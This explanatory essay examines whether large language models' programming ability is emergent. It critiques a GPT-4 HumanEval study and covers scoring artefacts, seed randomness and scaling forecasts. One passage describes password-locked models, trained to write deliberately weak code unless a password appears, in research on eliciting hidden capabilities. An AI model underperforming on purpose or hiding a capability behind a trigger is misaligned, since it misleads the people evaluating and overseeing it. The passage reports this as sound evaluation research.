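# Emergent general-purpose programming ability in large language models, and how to separate it from prompting effects

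## The claim about GPT-4 and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Some of that text is computer code, and these models can write working programs from a description in ordinary English. Researchers disagree about where this ability comes from. Some hold that it is emergent, meaning that a large enough model can program even though nobody set out to teach it, and that a plain request is enough to bring the ability out. Others suspect that high test scores depend a good deal on careful wording of the request, tools, repeated attempts, or test problems that appeared in the training data.

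Li and Murr (2024), in *HumanEval on LLMs Revisted in Late 2023*, made a strong claim of emergence. They tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and wrote of its potential to show "emergent, foundational AGI behaviors" when it writes code without prompt engineering. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine ability as broad as a person's. Prompt engineering is wording a request so that a model answers it better.

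GPT-4 is now several generations old. In late 2026, programming agents, models that can edit files and run the code they write, take on large software projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company's newest model helped engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agents keep improving exponentially on some kinds of work but do worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding. We therefore don't need evidence from GPT-4 to know that models can program. The open questions are where the ability comes from and how far it extends, and the claim about GPT-4 is a good case for learning how to ask them.

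### What Li and Murr did and found

Li and Murr tested OpenAI's models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* by Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. Some of the exercises are about as hard as a simple programming interview question. Li and Murr sent the problems to the models through OpenAI's API, which lets outside programs use a hosted model, then saved the answers and ran OpenAI's grading software on them.

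The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 85.73% with one attempt at each problem and 98.17% with ten. The June 2023 version scored 82.68% and 95.73%, and GPT-3.5, an earlier ChatGPT model, scored 72.19% and 89.02%. Li and Murr's table also lists the largest Codex model of 2021, which scored 28.81% and 46.81%. OpenAI's models had improved greatly on this test in a little over two years.

Li and Murr's conclusion from the improvement is much harder to accept. In the introduction, they offer the AGI idea as a theory and leave open whether such behaviour would come from the model or from prompting. In the discussion, however, they claim the result shows that GPT can "showcase AGI without the use of prompt engineering". They ran no experiment on prompts that could justify this stronger claim. To show what prompt engineering does for GPT-4, they quote 94.4% for a method named LATS and 91.0% for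 one named Reflexion, both of which wrap the model in a program for searching or for revising its work. Those figures come from other papers with different set-ups, so the gap of almost nine points between 94.4% and 85.73% can't measure what prompting adds.

Li and Murr also claim in the abstract that multistep prompts improve significantly on single requests, but their results contain no such comparison. Their limitations section refers to few-shot examples (solved problems placed in the prompt) as if the evaluation had used them, but they report no results for these either. They do acknowledge that they relied on one test set, one kind of task and essentially one model.

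The claim has four parts: GPT-4 programs well, this ability emerged, it needs no special prompting, and it is general. Li and Murr have good evidence that GPT-4 programs well, at least for short Python functions, but very little for the other three parts. Part of the problem is that "emerged" and "no special prompting" do not yet have definite meanings.

### From predicting text to passing a test

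Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They show the network a stretch of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. A model with only this training, on text and code, is a base model. It continues whatever document it is given. It will write a plausible second half for a Python file if given the first half, but it may respond to a question with more questions of the same kind instead of an answer.

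Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for results such as programs that run correctly. Nobody writes programming skill into the model by hand during pre-training or post-training. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the abilities of a new model as "discovered, not designed".

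Li and Murr call the models they tested base models, but their own table labels both versions of GPT-4 as ChatGPT models, which means both had been through post-training. The distinction matters because a skill found in a chat model could have come from either pretraining or post-training, and testing the finished model cannot show which.

A prompt is the text that a user or program sends to a model. A test is zero-shot if the prompt contains no solved examples and few-shot if it contains a few. In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, feedback, memory or several tries. Elicitation is any way of getting a model to show an ability it may already have, from a better prompt to a little further training.

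All of this is easier to see in a real problem. Here is one from HumanEval that Li and Murr reproduce, slightly shortened:

```
def generate_integers(a, b):
    """
    a, b: positive integers.
    Return the even digits between a and b, in ascending order.

    generate_integers(2, 8)    returns  [2, 4, 6, 8]
    generate_integers(8, 2)    returns  [2, 4, 6, 8]
    generate_integers(10, 14)  returns  []
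    """
```

The model has to write the rest of the function. Unit tests then check whether the function works. A unit test is code that calls a function with a known input and compares the output with the right answer. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem, and a program must pass all of them to count as correct. The tests for this problem call the function with 2 and 10, then 10 and 2, then 132 and 2, and the right answer each time is the list 2, 4, 6, 8. They also call it with 17 and 89, for which the right answer is an empty list.

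The word "digits" is easy to misread. Digits stop at 9, so there are no even digits between 10 and 14. Someone who reads quickly is likely to write a function that returns all the even *numbers* in the range, and only the third example shows that this is wrong. The program printed as an example answer in Li and Murr's paper makes this mistake. It agrees with the first two examples but would fail all four tests.

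So a prompt that nobody has engineered can still help a model a lot. It contains the function's signature (its name and inputs), a description, and often some worked examples. In this case, one of the examples clarifies something the description leaves unclear. "Without prompt engineering" can only mean that the experimenters added nothing to what the test's writers had already included.

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so two attempts at one problem can produce different programs. The pass rate of a problem is the probability that one sampled program passes all its tests. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled programs does, averaged over the problems. Li and Murr's 85.73% is pass@1 and their 98.17% is pass@10. Pass@10 can be high even on a problem the model usually gets wrong. Chen and colleagues show three problems for which a single program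 from the largest Codex model had a 90%, a 17% and a 0.5% chance of passing. With ten independent attempts, the chances would rise to nearly 100%, about 84% and about 5%.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) identify three types of claims that researchers have made about emergent abilities in language models. Some are about sharp improvement as models grow, some about abilities a model wasn't specifically trained for, and some about a model of the world that forms inside the network.

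**Emergence with scale.** The usual definition comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, they call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance stays near chance up to some model size, then rises well above chance. For three-digit addition, a standard example, Krakauer and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

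As CSET points out, the one-sentence definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though Wei and colleagues clearly intend both. Without them, the term would cover nearly any skill that improves as models get larger.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) raises a more basic objection. If developers had only ever built large models, there would be no record of small models failing, and nobody could call any ability emergent in this sense. The label depends on which models exist for comparison, not on what goes on inside them. This makes it hard to apply to GPT-4, because OpenAI published neither the model's size nor its training data, and outsiders have no series of smaller models trained in the same way. Li and Murr compare GPT-4 with Codex and GPT-3.5 instead, but those models differ from it in more than size, so the comparison can't show that size made the difference.

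Wei and colleagues measured many of their emergent abilities with few-shot prompts, which contain solved examples. They also count a prompting technique as emergent if it helps only models above a certain size. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps, for example, beat ordinary prompting only from about 100 billion parameters. By their definition, an ability can therefore be emergent and also depend on the prompt. Li and Murr treat emergence and prompt engineering as competing explanations, but the two explain different things.

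**Emergence without specific training** means that a model gained an ability its developers did not aim for, whether suddenly or gradually. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, argue that this can mean two things. One is that the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the skill. That would be remarkable, but nobody can check it for a commercial model with secret data. They doubt that anyone can check it even for open models, since researchers have no method for tracing an output to everything similar in the training text. The other is only that the developers did not know what their data contained. In that case, Rogers and Luccioni remark, training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what is on the web. They mention ChatGPT's chess moves, which look plausible but are often illegal.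 Such moves are unsurprising because people have posted many chess games online.

Programming fits the weaker reading much better than the stronger one, because the web is full of code. But by 2023 even the weaker reading was doubtful for OpenAI's models. The company had trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python two years earlier, so it probably intended GPT-4 to learn to program.

**Internal emergence.** Krakauer and colleagues want a stricter definition of emergence, modelled on physics. An engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules. By analogy, a language model's ability is emergent if a new and simpler mechanism has formed inside the network that explains and predicts the behaviour without reference to millions of separate parameters. They require this because language models take in enormous amounts of structured human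 knowledge, and an impressive output may reflect that knowledge without any internal reorganisation. A graph of test scores therefore can't establish emergence in their sense.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt the same standard in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. For experimenters, this means asking whether a compact circuit in the network tracks the ability, whether altering that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit makes the individual parameters irrelevant to the explanation. Researchers have begun to answer these questions for a handful of abilities, but no one has tested most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued in this way. Berti and colleagues also hold that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence of this kind.

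An ability can pass one of these tests and fail another, and it happens often. Chen and colleagues noticed that GPT-3, Codex's predecessor, could write simple programs although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it for code. That is emergence without specific training, in the weaker reading. Codex was the product of deliberate training on code, so it fails on that count. It fails as a case of emergence with scale too: its pass rate climbed smoothly with size, from 13.2% at 300 million parameters to 28.8% at 12 billion. (The more recent *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless lists specialised coding tasks among the abilities that appear suddenly in larger models.)

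Eight-digit addition, by contrast, appeared with scale in models trained specifically for it. In this example from Wei and colleagues, researchers had trained models to write out the intermediate steps of a sum, and the technique helped only in models with at least about 40 million parameters.

The best-known candidate for internal emergence involved no change of scale. Researchers trained a small network, OthelloGPT, only on legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. But a later study described this representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves.

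None of the three senses is enough to establish AGI. Krakauer and colleagues separate capability from intelligence, by which they mean solving a wide range of new problems quickly and efficiently by adapting a few ideas. A pocket calculator far exceeds people at arithmetic, but nobody thinks it is intelligent. Even if their definition of intelligence is too demanding, the breadth of an ability is a separate matter from its origin, and 164 exercises of a single type provide little evidence about breadth.

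### Having an ability and showing it

Li and Murr also switch freely between what GPT-4 did on a test and what it can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses an old distinction between competence and performance to separate the two. A system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Performance is the observed success, and poor performance does not prove that the competence is missing.

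*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that is easier to apply. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words, a reasonable prompt can tell the model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French-English dictionary.

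They also built models in which they deliberately made the two differ. For the coding experiment, they trained a capable 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a much weaker model's bad programs unless the prompt contained a password. Under ordinary prompts it looked like a poor programmer. Further training on a few good solutions, without the password, restored most of its skill, so a single earlier test with a plain prompt would have badly underestimated what it could do.

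For programming, the French dictionary corresponds to a prompt that spells out the algorithm step by step, so the model only has to translate it into Python. The other extreme is a prompt that only describes the task. Most real prompts fall between the two, and people can reasonably disagree about them, for example about whether the third example in `generate_integers` clarified the task or supplied part of the solution.

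A failed test, then, is weak evidence that an ability is absent. CSET argues that evaluations in general can show that a model has a capability but can hardly ever show that it lacks one. Success is better evidence, but a model may succeed for reasons that have little to do with the ability in question.

### Rival explanations of a high score

At least six things could explain a high score on a programming test, or the impression that the skill appeared suddenly. These explanations imply different results when an experimenter changes one condition and holds the others constant.

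| Explanation | Condition to change | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| A general ability to program | Set new problems and other kinds of programming task, or reword the prompt | The score holds up, allowing for difficulty |
| The metric | Give partial credit for the same answers | A sudden rise with model size becomes a gradual one |
| The number of attempts | Allow one attempt instead of many | The score falls, mainly on problems that the model solves only now and then |
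| Help in the prompt | Remove examples and hints | The score falls |
| Help from tools | Take away the scaffold, with its test results and chances to revise | The score falls |
| Remembered solutions | Use equally hard problems written after the model's training ended | The score falls on the new problems and stays high on the old ones |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A model might solve most of a test through skill, recall a few answers from its training data, and get a few more right because of a well-chosen example in the prompt. It is therefore useful to estimate how much of the score each explanation accounts for.

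Li and Murr's design rules out two of these explanations. Their figure of 85.73% comes from single attempts, so repetition cannot explain it, though repetition does explain the further 12 points at pass@10. They also report no scaffold, which rules out tools. The metric matters more for judging whether the rise from Codex to GPT-4 was sudden than for explaining how high GPT-4 scored.

That leaves general ability, the help already in HumanEval's prompts, and memory as possible explanations, and Li and Murr's experiment cannot separate them. Memory is a serious possibility because test problems or their solutions can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand to avoid this, because Codex had trained on a large fraction of the public code on GitHub, where solutions to many existing exercises were already available.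 But they then released HumanEval on GitHub, two years before Li and Murr gave it to GPT-4.

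## How a metric can make steady improvement look sudden

The usual evidence for emergence with scale is a graph of test scores that stays flat for smaller models and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule alone can produce such a graph. The models may have improved steadily, but a rule that gives credit only for perfect answers can hide the early gains.

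### Twenty steps that must all be right

The argument starts from pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in parameters cuts it by about the same proportion. The probability the model gives the correct token, *p*, is *e* raised to the power of minus the loss. A loss of 0.22 means *p* is about 0.80, and a loss of 0.01 means it is about 0.99. If loss falls smoothly, *p* rises smoothly towards 1.

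Now suppose that a task takes *L* steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of solving the task is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p* to the power *L*. For a program of 20 steps, this gives:

| Chance that each step is right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
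| 0.60 | 8 | 0.004% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

From the first row to the second, the model's errors halve, but its score stays close to zero. After the errors halve twice more, the score reaches 36%. The middle column shows steady progress, but someone who saw only the last column would think the model had changed suddenly around 0.90.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they marked each answer as right or wrong, accuracy on the longer answers rose suddenly with model size. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to reach the correct answer, and the improvement was gradual.

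"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a right-or-wrong mark for multiple-choice questions. The paper then reproduces the effect deliberately in small image classifiers whose accuracy rose gradually with size. Giving them credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly created an apparent emergent ability that nobody had reported before. The paper concludes only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, so others may be real.

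### Why programs do not follow the formula

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that this is false, but the formula worked well enough for their arithmetic problems. Errors in programs are much further from being independent.

Errors in a program tend to cluster. A model that reads "digits" as "numbers" in `generate_integers` may write correct code for the wrong task. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model gets all 20 steps right the 80% of the time it understands the task, and all 20 wrong otherwise. Its average success per step is 0.80, as in the second row of the table, but it solves 80% of the problems instead of 1%. Because the two rates are equal, all-or-nothing marking would not distort its progress.

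Steps also differ in difficulty. A model will almost always close a bracket correctly but may choose the right algorithm only half the time, and that one choice can decide the whole result. Finally, many different programs can be correct. Renaming one variable can make a program differ from the reference solution in a dozen places, but the program still passes every test. So the formula explains how steady progress *could* look sudden in code, but nobody can use it to calculate a model's actual pass rate from its loss.

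### A test too small to register rare successes

A small test can also hide early improvement. With one attempt at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, the lowest score above zero is 0.6%. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% would score zero about 85% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% would do so about 19% of the time. A score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of almost 2%. The true rate could therefore rise a hundredfold across several models, from 0.001% to 0.1%, while every measured score stayed at zero.

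When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more sums to test with, every GPT-3 model scored above chance, including the smallest. They also mention that there are often too few large models to compare. The GPT-3 models they used go from 6.7 billion parameters to 175 billion, a 26-fold step, and any rise inside that gap will look abrupt.

Berti and colleagues are not persuaded by the larger test. Its graphs have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 1% to 10%. Accuracy on the longer sums still went from under 10% to nearly 100% between the last two model sizes. They are right that changing the axis doesn't make this rise smaller. But the larger test does rebut a different claim, that the small models could not do the task at all.

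### The jump in usefulness remains

People who ask for a program want one that works. At 0.80 per step, the imaginary model above writes a working program about once in a hundred requests, and at 0.99 it does so about four times in five. That is a huge change for the user, even though the errors declined smoothly. But a programmer can repair a program that almost works, so usefulness is not purely all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues say they know of no study that measures whether people's judgments have such a threshold.

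Smooth substitute metrics can also measure the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 is only one token away from correct by edit distance, but it is off by 7,000. Partial credit for code has the same weakness. If we score programs for `generate_integers` by the share of its four tests they pass, a program that always returns an empty list gets 25%. A program that returns all the even numbers gets 0%, although it is only one misread word away from correct.

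A year before the mirage paper, Wei and colleagues found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved with model size even among models that scored no better than chance, but reported that this did not let them predict where the scores would start to rise. If the jump came only from the way answers were marked, a tester could use a smooth measure such as loss to make that prediction.

One set of multiple-choice results suggests why loss can improve before accuracy does. As the models grew, the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right one, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. This early improvement didn't make the models better at picking the right answer. Accuracy rose only at some larger size, when the losses for the right and wrong options separated.

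Measures that give partial credit can also create jumps. BLEU and ROUGE count words and phrases shared with a reference answer, and in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. The jumps that Wei and colleagues reported under such measures are therefore weaker evidence than they look. Wei and colleagues also found that the loss itself bent on three of the tasks, at the model size where the scores jumped, and this is harder to explain as an effect of the metric.

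### Thresholds in the training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and repeatedly tested them on 12 sets of questions during training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

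Scores improved from the start on eight of the sets. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a multiple-choice test with questions from 57 subjects, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2, so the threshold remained under a continuous metric. The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, improved earlier. This disagreement is important because Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to smooth away jumps on BIG-Bench.

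Du and colleagues calculate that a model's Brier score, where lower is better, can improve without the model getting better at answering questions. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average score of 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% gets 0.75, though both do no better than chance. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 can therefore come entirely from spreading probability more evenly. They suspect that this happened in the earlier BIG-Bench graphs, where by their reckoning only the largest model beat guessing. It is a good objection, and it applies to any smooth measure that has no baseline for guessing.

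Scores in their experiment climbed gradually after the threshold, so the result supports a definite starting point more than a sudden jump. They didn't check the word problems with a continuous measure. The threshold of 2.2 holds only for their training text and tokenizer. Berti and colleagues also cite a later experiment in which two models with matching loss differed greatly in ability.

### The same training with a different random seed

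Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They used 200 random seeds at each network size. A seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting values and the order of its data. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could mostly do the 40-digit sums and one that mostly could not.

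Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so for MMLU the researchers retrained only part of a small one. They took the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, reset its last layers to random values, and trained it further on news articles mixed with exam questions. They did this 80 times. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, one cluster of runs scored near 0% and the other scored 25% or more. Guessing gets 25%, so the real difference between the clusters is mostly a modest ability, which is giving an answer in the required form.

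All-or-nothing marking did not cause the clusters. For addition, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the loss on each answer's worst-predicted token, and the two clusters remained. They also remained on MMLU when measured by loss. But the distribution of overall training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, which would not have revealed the split.

An average over seeds can hide sudden jumps in scores. Suppose that every run scores either 0% or 90%, and that over five model sizes the share of successful runs goes from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises steadily, from 9% to 27%, 45%, 63% and 81%, although no run scores close to 45%. The most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. A developer who trains one model at each size will probably also see a sudden rise, at a size that depends partly on luck. Zhao and colleagues found that as networks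 grew, scores rose smoothly with some seeds and jumped with others.

On this account, the jump in a single run is real, but the chance of a jump changes gradually with model size. In the addition experiment, however, highly successful runs appeared suddenly when the networks reached three layers, which suggests a minimum capacity for the task. Most runs did not succeed until the networks were larger, so an experiment with only one run at each size could easily misjudge that minimum.

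These were small or partly reset networks, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar behaviour in Pythia, a family of open language models. Abilities arose sharply even when measured by the probability of the correct token, and their timing varied with the random seed. The paper suggests that overall loss can still decline smoothly if a model learns many small skills, each abruptly but at different times. This is a hypothesis, but it undermines the mirage argument's inference from smooth loss on all text to smooth progress on each task.

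Berti and colleagues describe a study of several thousand models from a public leaderboard that found no sharp transition on any of 12 tests. This is compatible with sudden jumps in individual models, because a curve fitted to thousands of different models averages over their jumps, much as an average over seeds does. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps, and that seems right.

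None of these experiments had a model write programs. Schaeffer and colleagues used arithmetic, BIG-Bench and image tasks, and Du and colleagues used exam questions, reading, general knowledge and word problems. Zhao and colleagues used addition, counting, MMLU and a grammar exercise. Wei and colleagues' loss analysis covered arithmetic, unscrambling words, phonetic spelling and three multiple-choice tasks. The results may not carry over to programming, because guessing gets perhaps 25% of multiple-choice questions right but almost never solves a programming problem, even though such a problem has countless right answers. The metric argument fits code well in one respect, since unit tests are usually scored all-or-nothing. Only experiments on code can show whether it explains any jump in programming ability.

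### What a tester should plot

The graph should show the pass rate from single attempts against model size, because this measure is closest to what users want. It is worth plotting on both a linear vertical axis, which shows the change in usefulness, and a logarithmic one, which shows changes among the weak models. Each point needs an error bar. A pass rate of zero should appear as an upper limit, such as "below 2%" when all 164 attempts fail, and more attempts will lower that limit.

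Evaluations should report a continuous measure alongside the pass rate, computed from the same models. For code, this could be the share of unit tests passed or the probability that the model gives to a known correct solution. Neither can replace the pass rate, since the share of tests passed can reward useless programs and the probability of one solution ignores other correct ones. Each also needs a baseline, such as the score of a program that always returns an empty list. If the continuous measure rises steadily above its baseline while the pass rate jumps, pass/fail scoring is the likely cause of the jump. If both start rising sharply at the same model size, the scoring is probably not the cause.

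*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also separating problems by difficulty, and repeating the test with varied prompts and without solved examples. Difficulty matters because mixing easy and hard problems can produce a steady overall curve even if the models go abruptly from failing each problem to solving it.

When a model size has several training runs, the tester should plot each run as its own dot, next to a curve showing the share of runs that reach a fixed score. With only one run at each size, which is normal for large models, the location of a jump is uncertain by an unknown amount, and the tester should note this in the caption. The tester should also choose the measures before seeing the results. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures for each and about 10 families of models, so there are tens of thousands of possible curves, and a few will look sudden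 by chance.

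## Whether programming ability has grown predictably with model size

Experiments mostly show programming ability growing steadily with model size, without the sudden jumps that researchers have reported on some other tasks. But greater size does little for a model trained on hardly any code, and nobody can yet predict much about performance on problems that small models never solve.

### Codex and its training data

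In 2021, Chen and colleagues trained Codex at eight sizes on the same Python code and ran every model on HumanEval:

| Parameters | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 25 million | 3.2% | 12.9% |
| 42 million | 5.1% | 15.6% |
| 85 million | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| 679 million | 16.2% | 41.0% |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

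The smallest model, a thousandth the size of the largest, still solved 2% of the problems. From 42 million parameters upward, each doubling in size added 2.6 to 3.3 percentage points to pass@1. Pass@100 rose less evenly, by 4 to 10 points per doubling, but neither measure jumped suddenly from near zero. Loss on unseen Python code fell by about 26% with every tenfold increase in size.

Training data mattered at least as much as size. A 12-billion-parameter GPT model, which OpenAI had not explicitly trained to write code, solved none of the problems with one attempt at each. Training on code raised the score at that size from 0% to 28.8%, while a thousandfold increase in size raised Codex's score from 2.0% to 28.8%. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored about 11% after training on a text collection that was 8% GitHub code. Codex with 300 million parameters scored 13.2%, more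 than GPT-J or the 12-billion-parameter GPT, so scores fell as size increased across these three models.

The comparison is imperfect because a different group trained GPT-J, and Codex was trained on 100 billion more tokens than the plain GPT models. But another result in the same paper supports this reading. Chen and colleagues expected Codex to benefit from starting as a GPT-3 model, which already handled English well. Codex learned faster that way but ended up no better than a model trained from scratch. They suggest this may be because there was so much code to learn from.

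Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple made a better-controlled comparison in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They trained two sets of models with the same method on different data. The first set, trained on a mixture with 15% code and 10% mathematics, got better at HumanEval as training compute increased. The second set, trained on a collection of web text called C4, continued to score about zero on code, which is chance level for writing programs. The largest C4 runs used 6×10²¹ FLOPs (arithmetic operations, the usual unit of training compute). At least up to that amount of compute, this is evidence against the strong reading of emergence without specific training, on which a model could learn to program from data that contained nothing relevant.

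Among models trained on code, the amount of code also matters. *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (2025) reports 420 training runs in seven programming languages, with models of up to 3.1 billion parameters. In all seven, increasing the data reduced loss more than increasing the model's size. *Scaling Laws for Code: A More Data-Hungry Regime* (2025) found that loss on code fell roughly as a power law in both model size and data across 117 models. The better of its two formulas predicted the loss of three larger runs to within about 1%. Both papers' results are about loss, and the previous section gave reasons not to treat loss as a stand-in for pass rate.

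### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

Chen and colleagues drew their curve after they had tested all the models. It is harder to forecast a pass rate before the model exists. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind, which the company registered before GPT-4 had finished training. It extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using a power law:

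−(mean of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here *C* is training compute, and α and *k* are positive constants fitted to the smaller models.

The mean of the logarithms differs from the usual pass rate. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, the ordinary average is 45%, but the mean of the logarithms corresponds to a geometric mean of 3%. Doubling the success rate on a hard problem changes this measure as much as doubling it on an easy one, so it shows progress on problems that the model still nearly always fails.

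An example with invented numbers shows how much improvement the law can produce without any break. Let *k* be 0.2, and let the left-hand side start at 4:

| Compute | −(mean of log pass rate) | Geometric mean pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 37% |

Someone who tested only the first and last of these four models would see programming ability rise from poor to fairly good. The results from all four show a clear trend, which makes the last model's result unsurprising.

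OpenAI left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It plotted results only for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It said the other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. It also said that larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on an individual problem.

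Very low pass rates are hard to measure, so OpenAI sensibly fitted its law only to problems that every model in the series solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This exclusion matters more than the miss because it removes exactly the problems on which an ability could be absent in the small models and present in GPT-4. By Wei and colleagues' definition, a predictable ability is not emergent. The forecast is good evidence that GPT-4's skill at the 149 easier exercises was largely predictable, but it remains an open question whether its skill at the hardest 15 was.

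OpenAI also reports ordinary HumanEval scores, which are not the quantity it had forecast. With no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 67.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%. OpenAI says it ran these benchmarks on the base model, so GPT-4 could solve about two thirds of the exercises before any post-training. Li and Murr's scores, from later chat versions, were about 16 and 19 points higher. Post-training, different prompts or newer training data could explain the difference, and the published results aren't enough to separate their effects.

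### Counting very rare successes

OpenAI did not publish its smaller models or enough detail for anyone to repeat the forecast. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an open attempt at a similar forecast in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code alone and the other on code mixed with general text.

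Their method, PassUntil, estimates pass rates for small models that would score zero on small tests. The tester keeps sampling programs for a problem until *r* of them have passed, and estimates the pass rate as *r*/*K*, where *K* is the number of samples this took. If *r* is 1 and the first success comes on the 2,500th attempt, the estimate is 0.04%. Hu and colleagues set *r* to 1 or 2 and usually limited sampling to 100,000 attempts. They found that small models had success rates of around one in 100,000 on tasks where an ordinary test would record zero, and that these rates rose steadily with model size.

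The paper estimates the success rate as *r*/*K*, or successes divided by attempts, but doesn't discuss that this is too high on average when successes are rare. It is the maximum likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed result most probable. If the true rate is 1%, *r*/*K* averages about 4.7% when *r* is 1 and 1.9% when *r* is 2. This could inflate the scores of the weakest models most and flatten the curve. A tester can avoid the problem by waiting for at least two successes and using (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1), which is correct on average.

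To forecast larger models, Hu and colleagues needed a formula. They assumed that the loss on each token of a correct program falls towards zero as the same power of model size *N*. Multiplying the token probabilities, as in the earlier twenty-step example, then gives the whole program a probability of *e* to the power of −*cN*^(−α). Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

log(−log(pass rate)) = log *c* − α log *N*

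This is essentially OpenAI's law with size in place of compute. The derivation assumes that one correct program is much more likely than all the others, which is doubtful for code. However, results from Codex give some support for multiplying probabilities. When Chen and colleagues built artificial problems by chaining simple operations on text, each extra operation cut the 12-billion-parameter model's pass rate by a factor of two to three. In any case, Hu and colleagues' HumanEval results fell close to a straight line.

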